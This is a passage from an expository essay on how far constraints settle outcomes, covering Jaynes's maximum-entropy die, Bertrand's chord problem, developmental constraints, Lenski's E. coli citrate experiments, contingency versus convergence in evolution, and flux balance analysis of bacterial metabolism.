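Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average is 4.5 when λ is about −0.371. Each face is then about 1.45 times as probable as the one before, and the six probabilities are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. This distribution has an entropy of 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die and 1 for the die that shows only fours and fives.

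Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, justifies the choice of entropy by counting sequences. If M tosses of a die produce m<sub>1</sub> ones, m<sub>2</sub> twos and so on, these results can occur in W = M!/(m<sub>1</sub>! m<sub>2</sub>! … m<sub>6</sub>!) different orders. For large M, (log W)/M approaches the entropy of the proportions, so the most sequences produce the proportions with the greatest entropy. For example, equal numbers of threes, fours, fives and sixes average 4.5 and have an entropy of 2 bits. In 1,000 tosses, the maximum-entropy proportions with the same average can occur in more than 10<sup>90</sup> times as many sequences as these equal numbers.

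Jaynes called his distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information" and did not claim that the die will show these frequencies. According to van Enk, he later wrote that his solution applies only to a single toss and can't be used to make any statement about frequencies. *Prior Probabilities* claims that if the calculation includes every constraint that operates in the experiment, the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely ones. A die that shows only fours and fives would not meet this condition, because something about its construction rules out the other four faces.

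The answer also depends on what one counts. van Enk supposes that the die has a fixed but unknown chance of showing each face, and treats every possible set of six chances as a different die. He then works out the probabilities in two ways, first by applying maximum entropy to the possible dice, and second by giving them all equal weight and discarding those whose average isn't 4.5.

| Face | Jaynes | Maximum entropy over possible dice | Discarding dice with the wrong average |
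|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.068 ± 0.069 | 0.062 ± 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.083 ± 0.083 | 0.078 ± 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.106 ± 0.103 | 0.103 ± 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.145 ± 0.133 | 0.153 ± 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.218 ± 0.176 | 0.262 ± 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.380 ± 0.214 | 0.342 ± 0.196 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations, and they are so large that van Enk thinks it somewhat futile to argue about which estimate for a six is the most reasonable. But the standard deviations matter to someone betting on two sixes in a row. The middle column gives a probability of 0.380² + 0.214², or about 19 per cent, compared with 14 per cent from squaring 0.380 alone. The first six is evidence that the die is biased towards sixes, so it makes the second more probable.

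### Bertrand's chord problem

If all we know about a die is that it has six faces, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of one sixth. The principle of indifference gives the same result. Under this principle, which goes back to Laplace, someone with no reason to favour any possibility over another should assign them all equal probabilities. The main objection is that one can often describe the same possibilities in several ways, and equal probabilities under one description are unequal under another.

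In the 1880s, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated this with a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. He asked how likely a chord drawn at random is to be longer than a side of the triangle. Each side lies half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre.

- If the midpoint is equally likely to be at any distance from the centre, from zero to the full radius, the answer is 1/2.
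- If each end of the chord is equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, we can turn the triangle so that one corner is at one end. The chord is longer than a side if its other end lies on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the answer is 1/3.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle's area, it has to fall inside a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

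The same chords are possible in all three cases, and only the probability measure differs. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) treats indifference as a constraint that narrows the possible distributions without necessarily fixing one. For the chord, indifference requires only that rotating the circle not change the probabilities, and the paper proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with this requirement.

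In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) replied that the question contains more symmetry than this. He imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so if the question has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when the circle is slightly smaller or slightly to the side.

Requiring chords to be distributed in the same way in circles of any size eliminates 1/3. If the ends of the chords are spread evenly around a circle, some of the chords also cross a concentric circle half as wide. About 48 per cent of those have a part inside the smaller circle that is longer than a side of its inscribed equilateral triangle, when the figure should be 33 per cent. Jaynes shows that the only distributions that pass this test are those in which the midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre with probability (r/R)<sup>q</sup>,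 where R is the radius and q is some positive number. The answer to Bertrand's question is then (1/2)<sup>q</sup>, which can still be anything between 0 and 1. Requiring the distribution to stay the same when the circle is moved sideways eliminates every value except q = 1, which gives 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a circle five inches across. The lengths of 128 chords, enough to tell 1/2 from 1/3, fitted his distribution very closely, although Jaynes admitted that results from other people would be more convincing. He also accepted that a precise machine could toss straws to produce any distribution. His prediction applies to someone whose aim is uncertain over an area much larger than the circle, so it relies on a fact about the thrower that isn't part of Bertrand's question.

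Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that the same symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers, and to others, depending on how one selects the chord. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) describes Drory's alternative, which is to impale the straws on darts and throw the darts. If the darts land evenly over the floor, each straw points in a random direction, and only darts that land inside the circle count, then the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle about 61 per cent of the time, whatever the circle's size or position. Jaynes instead counts every straw that crosses the circle, including those whose darts would have landed outside it.

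Drory's objection seems right about the question as Bertrand asked it. Symmetry gives a unique answer only after someone has specified what counts as selecting a chord. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), however, claims that there is a unique solution if the question is unambiguous and one applies indifference at the level where the random selection takes place. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that neither distinguishing several questions nor finding a unique answer to one of them has resolved the paradox.

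Jaynes could not see how to apply his method to another well-known problem, finding the probability that a mixture of water and wine is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. If every share of wine from one half to one is equally probable, the answer is 1/2. But if every ratio of water to wine from zero to one is equally probable, the answer is 1/3, because a mixture that is at least three-quarters wine has a ratio of at most one third. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the symmetries.

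### When counting predicts well

Counting the allowed outcomes is most useful when nearly all of them give about the same value for the quantity being predicted. Jaynes accepted that maximum entropy gives reliable predictions only for quantities with a sharply peaked distribution. In statistical mechanics, the typical relative width of the peak is about 10<sup>−12</sup>. The distribution for the next toss of his die has no such peak, and a bet on a six, the most probable face, would lose about 65 per cent of the time.

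The prediction doesn't require exactly equal weights. If some sequences of 1,000 tosses were more probable than equal weighting implies, but none by a factor of more than 10,000, the share of heads would still fall outside 40 to 60 per cent less than once in 100,000 attempts. The prediction fails for the bent coin because the effect of its bias multiplies with every toss, making a sequence with 700 heads more than 10<sup>35</sup> times as probable as it would be with a fair coin. Uneven weights also matter for biological forms, because development produces some more readily than others, and for counting arguments about trained models.

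The parts must also vary more or less independently. If someone glues 1,000 coins to a board, all with the same side up, and tosses the board, each coin may still land heads half the time, but the share of heads will always be zero or 100 per cent.

A constraint is useful for prediction only while it stays in force. Van Enk points out that physicists can base predictions on the total energy of an isolated gas because collisions conserve it. If they measured the sum of the fourth powers of the molecules' momenta instead, a single collision would change the value. Prediction also depends on the system's history. Just after someone removes a partition that held a gas in the left half of a box, the molecules are still in the left half, even though that arrangement is rare among the possible ones.

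Persistent errors can reveal a constraint that the calculation left out. Jaynes gives the example of the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, whose method amounted to maximising entropy for a given average energy. By 1900, physicists knew that this method, applied to classical mechanics, gave the wrong values for heat capacities and other properties. Real systems always had less entropy than it predicted, which suggested that some further condition was restricting their microstates. Over the following decades, Planck, Einstein, Debye and Bohr found that condition, which is that the energy of a system such as an atom can take only discrete values, whereas classical mechanics allows a continuous range.

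## How far do constraints settle the course of evolution?

Counting possible forms reveals little about which ones living things take unless the count allows for everything that restricts them. Adult centipedes, for example, have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, depending on the species, but the number of pairs is almost always odd. Natural selection alone doesn't explain this well, because 21 and 23 pairs would have to be useful and 22 harmful. More likely, centipede embryos form their segments in a way that rarely produces an even number of pairs.

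Biologists call such a restriction a developmental constraint. In 1985, the British biologist John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues defined it as a bias or limit that the make-up and workings of the developing system impose on the variants organisms produce. The definition covers both hard and soft constraints.

Physical limits apply to every organism, whatever its ancestry. Natural selection can make an existing variant common or eliminate it, but can't produce it. Developmental constraints affect which variants arise, and they can change as development evolves. Biologists don't always distinguish these factors in the same way. Gilbert's *Developmental Constraints* (2000), for example, treats physical constraints as one kind of developmental constraint.

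Breeders can tell a developmental constraint from natural selection by doing the selecting themselves. Patrícia Beldade, Paul Brakefield and their colleagues did this with an African butterfly that has two eyespots on its forewing. They soon bred butterflies with one large eyespot and one small one, in either combination. But when they tried to make one eyespot more golden and the other blacker, the two colours kept changing together. Development therefore restricts the colours of the eyespots much more than their sizes.

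Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, objects to the idea of a constraint because the term suggests that, without development, bodies would vary equally in every direction. Without development there would be no bodies, so he prefers to say that development determines which variations are possible. His objection is about which set of possibilities to compare real animals with. Centipedes with an even number of pairs of legs are missing from the set one can draw, but they may never have belonged to the set that centipede embryos can produce.

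### The width of a blood vessel

Physical limits often leave a range of possible forms. When blood flows smoothly through a narrow tube, the resistance is 8ηL/(πr⁴), where η is the blood's viscosity, L the tube's length and r its radius. Halving the radius therefore multiplies the resistance by 16.

If blood three times as viscous as water moves at half a millimetre per second through a capillary one millimetre long and four micrometres in radius, the formula gives a pressure drop of about 750 pascals. A capillary half as wide would need 12,000 pascals to carry the same flow, which is nearly all the pressure a human heart supplies. The formula is only rough at this scale, because red blood cells have to squeeze through in single file, but it shows why vessels can't be arbitrarily narrow.

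Diffusion sets an upper limit on the radius of a capillary. Oxygen has to diffuse from the blood into the surrounding tissue, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. It takes about six thousandths of a second to diffuse five micrometres, but about four minutes to diffuse a millimetre. If blood spends two seconds in a capillary, oxygen can diffuse about 90 micrometres in that time, so in a much wider vessel most of it would pass through without reaching the wall. On these assumptions, the radius can be anything from a little over two micrometres to about 90.

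Animals combine wide and narrow vessels. Arteries carry blood over long distances with little resistance, then branch into huge numbers of capillaries. Sixteen tubes with half the radius of a single tube have the same total resistance as that tube, but four times the cross-section and eight times the wall area. Blood therefore moves through them at a quarter of the speed, with more time and more surface for exchange.

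A further condition can reduce the range to one value. In 1926, the American physiologist Cecil Murray supposed that each blood vessel has the radius that requires the least power from the body. Pushing blood of viscosity η at a flow rate Q through a vessel of length L and radius r takes a power of 8ηLQ²/(πr⁴). Maintaining the blood inside it takes kπr²L, where k is the power needed per unit of volume. The first quantity falls as the radius grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when r³ = (4Q/π)√(η/k). If a vessel splits into two equal branches, each should then be about 79 per cent as wide as the original. Many arteries come close to this, but fluid mechanics and diffusion don't require it, so the rule works only to the extent that natural selection has favoured vessels that use less energy.

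### The order of five mutations

In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) measured how far natural selection restricts the route to a particular result. They studied an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in its gene together make bacteria far more resistant to cefotaxime, a newer antibiotic, and these mutations can occur in 120 different orders.

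The researchers built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put each into *E. coli*, and measured the concentration of cefotaxime needed to stop the bacteria growing. The concentration was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre with none of the mutations and about 4,100 with all five. They assumed that a mutation spreads through a population only if it increases resistance, and that it either spreads or disappears before the next one occurs. On these assumptions, the five mutations can accumulate in a given order only if each one increases resistance when it is added.

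Only 18 of the 120 possible orders of the five mutations increase resistance at every step. Three of the mutations don't increase resistance on their own, which rules out the 72 orders that begin with one of them. Another 30 fail at a later step.

They fail because a mutation's effect can depend on which others are already present. The mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active. M182T brings no measurable benefit on its own, but after G238S it raises the concentration of cefotaxime that the bacteria can withstand from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. Biologists call it sign epistasis when the same mutation can help in one combination and do nothing or cause harm in another.

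The 18 open orders aren't equally probable. If all helpful mutations are equally likely to spread next, four orders account for half of the expected cases. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, as seems realistic, two orders account for half.

Every combination except the full set of five has at least one helpful mutation still available, so a population can't get stuck before it has all five. In this model, selection determines the final combination but only narrows the possible orders in which the mutations arrive. Ruling out some orders reduces the uncertainty about the order from 6.9 bits to 4.2, measured as in the example of the three numbers. The uncertainty is lower still because some of the remaining orders are much more probable than others.

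Weinreich and colleagues suggest that much protein evolution may be similarly repeatable. For a second enzyme, they calculated that at most 29 per cent of the orders were open. But their count for cefotaxime covers only five mutations and one antibiotic. Bacteria might get around a harmful step by acquiring a sixth mutation, by losing one of the five and regaining it later, or by picking up genes from other bacteria. So there are more than 18 routes to high resistance, even if most of the direct ones are closed.

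### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, the American biologist Richard Lenski started an experiment in which twelve populations of *E. coli* evolve in parallel. He founded them from the same strain, and they were identical at first except for a harmless genetic marker that distinguishes six from the other six. Every day, researchers transfer one hundredth of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can revive years later.

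*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes the twelve populations after more than 65,000 generations. All of them grew faster than their ancestor and had larger cells. Many of the same genes had mutated in several or all of the populations, but rarely at the same letter of DNA. Half of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates. Most had reached similar fitness on glucose, meaning they would compete about equally well there, but they differed considerably on other foods. The populations were therefore very similar in their fitness on glucose, less similar in which genes had mutated, and quite different in their individual mutations.

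The liquid also contains a large amount of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't absorb when oxygen is present. By about generation 31,500, some cells in one population had begun to feed on it. At first they used it very inefficiently and made up only about 0.5 per cent of the population. After generation 33,000, once further mutations had made them much better at it, the population grew to several times its previous size. None of the other eleven populations had acquired the ability by the time of the 2018 review.

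This could have resulted from a single, extremely rare mutation that might have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or it could have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. To find out, Blount, Borland and Lenski (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008) revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation was enough, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users.

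| Replay experiment | Citrate users from samples up to generation 15,000 | Citrate users from generation 20,000 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers for about 3,700 generations | 0 of 12 populations | 4 of 60 populations |
| 59 days on plates with citrate | 0 of 40 cultures | 5 of 300 cultures |
| 45 days on plates with citrate, with many more cells | 0 of 800 cultures | 8 of 2,000 cultures |

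All 17 successes came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The third experiment is inconclusive on its own, because chance would produce such a strong tendency towards late samples about 8 per cent of the time. For the three experiments combined, that probability is less than one in 10,000. An unrelated mutation occurred at almost exactly the same rate in the later bacteria as in the ancestor, so the later bacteria didn't mutate faster in general.

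Earlier mutations had thus made the new ability easier to evolve, but they hadn't made it inevitable. Even among the late samples, the great majority of replays produced no citrate users. Blount and colleagues estimated that strains that had already produced citrate users did so again at a rate of 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation, hundreds of times lower than the rate for a typical change to a single letter of DNA.

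Later research traced the ability to use citrate to a duplicated gene for a protein that transports it. The new copy ended up next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. But this change had to occur at the right time. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the ability would have been slightly useful even to the ancestor. But early in the experiment, other mutations brought much larger gains on glucose, and any rare citrate users would have lost out to the bacteria that had them. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had made the ability slightly useful again and competition had slowed.

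Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde of the University of Idaho dispute that the case is strong evidence of contingency, and restated their position in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). Their group had earlier kept *E. coli* for long periods with citrate and very little else to eat, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains, some in as few as 12 generations. These strains had the same kinds of genetic change as Lenski's population.

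The Idaho experiment shows that *E. coli* doesn't need 30,000 generations of preparation to evolve the ability to use citrate. This doesn't conflict with the replays, because the two groups set different conditions. In Lenski's experiment, fresh glucose arrives every day and favours the cells that use it fastest. In the Idaho experiment, a cell that could use even a little citrate had an enormous advantage. The outcome is highly repeatable under the Idaho conditions, but under Lenski's it depends heavily on a population's history.

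### Forms that many gene sequences produce

Some forms are also easier to reach by mutation because far more gene sequences produce them. The physicist Ard Louis and his colleagues at Oxford have studied this in RNA, a chain molecule made of four kinds of unit (A, C, G and U) that folds back on itself where units pair up. A chain of 20 units has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences, but these fold into only about 11,000 patterns of pairing. On average, 100 million sequences fold into each pattern, but the number varies enormously between patterns.

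Simple arithmetic accounts for part of the difference. An unpaired position can hold any of the four units, but two paired positions can hold only six of the 16 possible combinations (AU, UA, CG, GC, GU and UG). A pattern with three pairs is therefore compatible with 6³ × 4¹⁴ sequences, or about 58 billion, and one with eight pairs with 6⁸ × 4⁴, or about 430 million. These are upper limits, because many of the sequences are more stable in another fold.

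Random mutations are much more likely to produce a common pattern than a rare one. In *The Arrival of the Frequent* (2014), Schaper and Louis used simulations to show that this bias can outweigh natural selection. A common pattern can take over a population even when a much fitter one is possible, because the fitter one doesn't arise in time for selection to favor it.

Louis's group found a similar bias in protein clusters. Many proteins work in clusters of identical copies that stick together, and most of these clusters are highly symmetrical. A ring of four copies needs only one kind of joint, repeated four times, whereas the gene for an irregular cluster has to specify several kinds. More gene sequences should therefore produce the ring.

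Symmetrical clusters might also be common because they work better. To separate the two explanations, Iain Johnston, Louis and their colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and Simplicity Spontaneously Emerge from the Algorithmic Nature of Evolution*, simulated the evolution of clusters of 16 square tiles and gave every such cluster the same fitness, so that selection could not favour symmetry. Nearly all of the about 13 million possible shapes are asymmetrical, yet the simulations produced highly symmetrical shapes far more often than expected from their tiny share of the total. Selection may still contribute to the symmetry of real proteins.

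The rules of folding or assembly, together with the mutation rates, determine a probability measure, so we don't have to choose one as we do in Bertrand's chord problem. This measure describes how likely different forms are to arise, before natural selection changes how common they are.

### Contingency and convergence

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the distant past and letting it run again. He thought the result would be completely different each time, and doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", even in a million replays.

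Blount and colleagues point out that Gould described two different thought experiments. In one, life restarts from exactly the same state, so only later chance events can change the outcome. In the other, the starting state is slightly different. Lenski's twelve populations come close to the first. Researchers test something like the second when they move populations that have already diverged into the same new environment.

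Gould's argument depends on interactions between mutations as well as on chance. If each mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, selection would eventually collect the same helpful ones in every replay. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* states that later changes depend on earlier ones if mutations interact. But interactions aren't enough to change the final result. The mutations in the cefotaxime enzyme interact strongly, and all 18 open orders still lead to the same combination.

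The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris reached the opposite conclusion, based on convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a light-sensitive layer, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he wrote that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, his view is that replaying life would change only minor details.

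Vertebrates and octopuses evolved the same optical design separately, which supports him, but their eyes are wired differently, which supports Gould. In a vertebrate's eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive layer and have to pass through it, which leaves a blind spot, whereas in an octopus's eye they run behind it, so there is none. There is no sign that natural selection is gradually removing this difference.

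A list of convergent features can't show how often convergence happens, because it leaves out cases in which lineages faced the same problem and evolved different solutions or none. Woodpeckers drill into wood with their beaks and pull out grubs with their tongues, while the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws a hole with its teeth and pulls them out with a long, thin finger. Both get the grubs, but each lineage had to modify the body parts it inherited. Convergent lineages may also share genes that make the same solution easier to reach, in which case they aren't fully independent tests of whether evolution repeats itself.

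Experiments provide a fairer count, because researchers record every run. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including bacteria, viruses and more complex organisms. Populations that started out the same usually evolved in similar ways, especially in overall fitness. In one study, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and switched them to another sugar, maltose. Their fitness varied greatly at first but was nearly the same after 1,000 generations. However, the more two populations had diverged beforehand, the less selection tended to make them similar again.

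Evolution can also be both repeatable and dependent on history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, a 2024 study of bacteria left for years without fresh nutrients, reports extreme parallelism between populations and frequent contingency. Contingency here means that a mutation is helpful only after certain others. If those earlier mutations occur in nearly every population, the later one can too, making it both contingent and predictable.

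The evidence therefore favours Conway Morris on how well closely related populations do under the same conditions. It favours Gould on the details of how they do it, and increasingly on lineages that have been separate for a long time. Their disagreement about humans is harder to settle. Conway Morris thought something like human intelligence was almost bound to evolve on a planet like this one. Nobody can replay the Earth's history, and the experiments cover decades of microbial evolution, a weak basis for extrapolating over billions of years.

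### Can there be a law of evolution?

Gould and Conway Morris disagreed about how many outcomes were possible. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue that no one could list them. Stuart Kauffman, an American biologist, also co-wrote the 1985 paper that defined developmental constraints.

They begin with entailment in physics, the deduction of a motion from a law and its initial and boundary conditions. Physicists first choose the quantities that matter, such as position and momentum. All the possible values of these quantities make up the phase space, which stays the same while the system moves through it.

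Longo and colleagues argue that no law entails the evolution of life, because biologists can't specify in advance the functions and environments that might arise. What matters about a part of an organism is what it does for the organism, and any part has an indefinite number of possible uses. The swim bladder, which helps fish control their depth, probably evolved from the lungs of early fish, but nobody listing the functions of a lung beforehand would have had a procedure for including this one. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside them, so the change created a new environment as well as a new organ. Without a list of possible functions and environments, biologists can write neither the equations of motion nor the boundary conditions. Longo and colleagues say that the swim bladder "enables" the worm, meaning that it makes the worm's way of life possible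 without causing the worm to evolve.

They also point out that life can only ever reach a tiny fraction of the possible molecules. A protein of 200 amino acids can have 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, different sequences. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe had made a new one in every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) since the Big Bang, they would have made only about 10¹⁴¹. Which proteins exist therefore depends on history. But they accept that this isn't enough to establish their conclusion. A cooling glass also reaches only a few of its possible states, and how it cools determines which ones, yet physicists can describe all the possible states in a single, fixed phase space.

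Their conclusion contains two claims. One is that the past and the laws of nature don't determine which organisms evolve. They support this by noting that some mutations result from quantum events, which they regard as undetermined. If they are right, the claim follows whether or not anyone can list the possible functions. The claim would still allow a law that assigns probabilities to the outcomes.

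The stronger claim is that there can't be a probabilistic law either, because there is no fixed set of outcomes to which it could assign probabilities. This claim relies on the argument that biological functions can't all be listed, but a set can be well defined even if no procedure can list its members. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can list exactly those computer programs that run forever, yet each program's instructions still determine whether it stops. Similarly, the uses of a lung might be impossible to list even if physics determined which of them evolved.

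The answer also depends on how one describes the outcomes. Anyone can specify all DNA sequences of a given length, and Weinreich and colleagues built and tested every combination of their five mutations. Longo and his co-authors would reply that natural selection acts on whole organisms in their environments, and that one can't tell from a list of sequences what any of them will be useful for. That seems right, and it is a serious obstacle to a general theory that predicts new functions. It limits what biologists can say in advance, but it doesn't show that the underlying physics leaves the outcome open.

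The obstacle is also smaller where the environment is simple and the researchers control it. Lenski's group had already considered that one of their populations might evolve to use citrate, because they knew the liquid contained it and *E. coli* already had the means to digest it. They could not have predicted which population would do it, or that it would take about 31,500 generations.

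## How can one measure what a constraint leaves open?

Weinreich and colleagues studied only five mutations, so they could check all 120 possible orders. Most systems have far too many possible outcomes for that, so researchers use other methods. One is to calculate the lowest and highest value each quantity can take under the constraints. Another is to run the process many times under the same constraints and see how much the results differ.

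### Two routes to the same output

A cell turns food into new cell material through a network of chemical reactions. Biologists call the rate of a reaction its flux, and they use flux balance analysis to work out which fluxes are possible. Orth, Thiele and Palsson (2010), in *What is flux balance analysis?*, describe two kinds of constraint. Balance equations require the cell to make and use each internal compound at the same rate. Upper and lower limits restrict each flux separately.

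A hypothetical cell takes in at most 10 units of sugar per second and can turn it into a product by either of two routes. Route A can carry at most 8 units per second and Route B at most 6. The four fluxes are the intake, A, B and the output. The intake and the output must each equal A + B, so two degrees of freedom remain.

Now suppose the cell makes as much product as possible. The intake limits the output to 10, so A + B = 10. B can't carry more than 6, so A must carry at least 4. A can't carry more than 8, so B must carry at least 2. The output is fixed at 10, but A can still carry anything from 4 to 8, and B anything from 2 to 6. Each range is 4 units wide because the two routes could carry 14 units between them, 4 more than they need to.

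| Conditions | Route A | Route B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and limits only | 0–8 | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Output of at least 9 | 3–8 | 1–6 | 9–10 |
| Highest possible output | 4–8 | 2–6 | 10 |
| Highest possible output, with A limited to 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Highest possible output and least total flux, if B has more steps | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The ranges for A and B can't be combined freely. The flux through A can be 8 and the flux through B can be 6, but not both at once, because the cell would need 14 units of sugar. At the highest output, choosing the flux through A also determines the flux through B, so only one degree of freedom is left.

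Lowering A's limit from 8 to 4 removes all the spare capacity. A must then carry 4 and B must carry 6. The output is still 10, so someone who measured only the output wouldn't notice the change.

A second objective can also fix the fluxes. Suppose that route A takes two reactions and route B takes three, and that the cell keeps the total flux through all of them as low as possible because making enzymes takes resources. Since A + B = 10, the total is 2A + 3B = 20 + B, which is smallest when B carries its minimum of 2 and A carries 8. *Genome-Scale Metabolic Reconstruction and in Silico Perturbation Analysis of the Polar Diatom* uses this objective to obtain a single set of fluxes for a polar alga. But if both routes took two reactions, the total would be 20 no matter how the cell divided the sugar, and the range of possible fluxes would be as wide as before.

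### The range of fluxes in *E. coli*

For a real organism, researchers list all the fluxes in a vector v and write the balance equations as Sv = 0. Each row of the matrix S stands for a compound and each column for a reaction. Each entry is the number of molecules of the compound that the reaction makes, with a minus sign if it uses them up. In the imaginary cell, the row for sugar is (1, −1, −1, 0), because the intake supplies sugar, both routes use it and the output doesn't involve it.

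Realistic networks have more reactions than compounds, so the equations have no unique solution. Researchers usually assume that the cell grows as fast as it can and find the maximum rate by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. For *E. coli* with a realistic limit on its glucose uptake and as much oxygen as it can use, Orth and colleagues report a maximum growth rate of 1.65 per hour, so the population doubles every 25 minutes. Without oxygen, the rate is 0.47 per hour and doubling takes about 88 minutes. Both figures agree well with experiments. The calculation doesn't require knowing how fast each enzyme works, but it can't give the concentrations of the compounds, and in its basic form it leaves out how cells switch genes on and off.

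Linear programming returns one set of fluxes, even when many others allow equally fast growth. *The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models* (Mahadevan and Schilling, 2003) examines how far the fluxes of *E. coli* can vary among these equally good solutions. The method, now known as flux variability analysis, holds growth at its maximum and calculates the lowest and highest possible flux for each reaction, so a network of 1,000 reactions takes 2,000 further calculations.

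*Genome-Scale In Silico Models of E. coli Have Multiple Equivalent Phenotypic States* (2004) applies this method to a model with 931 internal reactions under 136 growth conditions, which differ in the food available and in whether there is oxygen. The average optimal solution used 294 of the reactions. On average, 49 reactions could change their flux without slowing growth, including many of those that break down sugar and release energy. But in 134 of the 136 conditions, every optimal solution had the same fluxes between the cell and its surroundings, such as the uptake of food and the release of waste. In this model, maximum growth nearly always determines what a cell exchanges with its surroundings but leaves open much of what happens inside.

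The study also compares these ranges with lists of up to 500 optimal solutions for each condition. When oxygen was present, the first 150 solutions were enough to identify every reaction that could vary. But for some foods, even all 500 covered less than the full range of the fluxes. A collection of examples can therefore show that a quantity can vary but understate how much.

Some reactions have much more freedom than others. Rowe, Palsson and King (2018), in *Escher-FBA*, hold growth at 0.870 per hour in a small model of *E. coli* whose maximum growth rate is 0.874. One step in the main pathway for breaking down glucose can then have a flux between 15.44 and 16.68 millimoles per hour per gram of dry cells. A step in a side route, the glyoxylate shunt, can have any flux from 0 to 2.64, so the cell can use the shunt or leave it idle. Some of this freedom may come from letting growth fall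 half a per cent below its maximum, just as accepting an output of 9 instead of 10 widened both ranges in the imaginary cell.

Real cells often fall much further short of maximum growth than that. According to *Estimating Metabolic Fluxes Using a Maximum Network Flexibility Paradigm*, the measured growth rates of *E. coli* and yeast are 60 to 80 per cent of the calculated maximum. Assuming maximum growth shrinks the combined range of the fluxes to 10 to 30 per cent of what it would otherwise be. Much of the method's precision therefore comes from the objective, which is a guess about what natural selection has achieved rather than a law of chemistry.

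### Do evolving cells reach the calculated optimum?

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, tested this guess by letting bacteria evolve. Their *E. coli* at first grew on glycerol at well below the calculated maximum for the glycerol and oxygen it consumed. After 40 days, or about 700 generations, its growth rate had risen from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour and was close to the maximum. A second culture ended up in nearly the same place by a slightly different path. A third, which started from a different state and grew at a higher temperature, also came to match the calculation. The researchers had built the model beforehand and didn't adjust it to fit the results. They concluded that one can predict where such evolution ends but not the path it takes.

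On malate, succinate and acetate, the bacteria used food and oxygen in the best ratio from the start and kept to it as they evolved. Their growth still sped up by about 20 per cent, because they took up both more quickly. Flux balance analysis couldn't have predicted this gain, since it treats the rate of uptake as given.

When food uptake is fixed, the fastest growth is also the most growth per unit of food. Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* that flux balance analysis therefore maximises yield, whereas selection in most laboratory cultures favours speed. They compared 23 evolved populations of *E. coli* with their ancestors, using labelled carbon atoms to trace the fluxes inside the cells.

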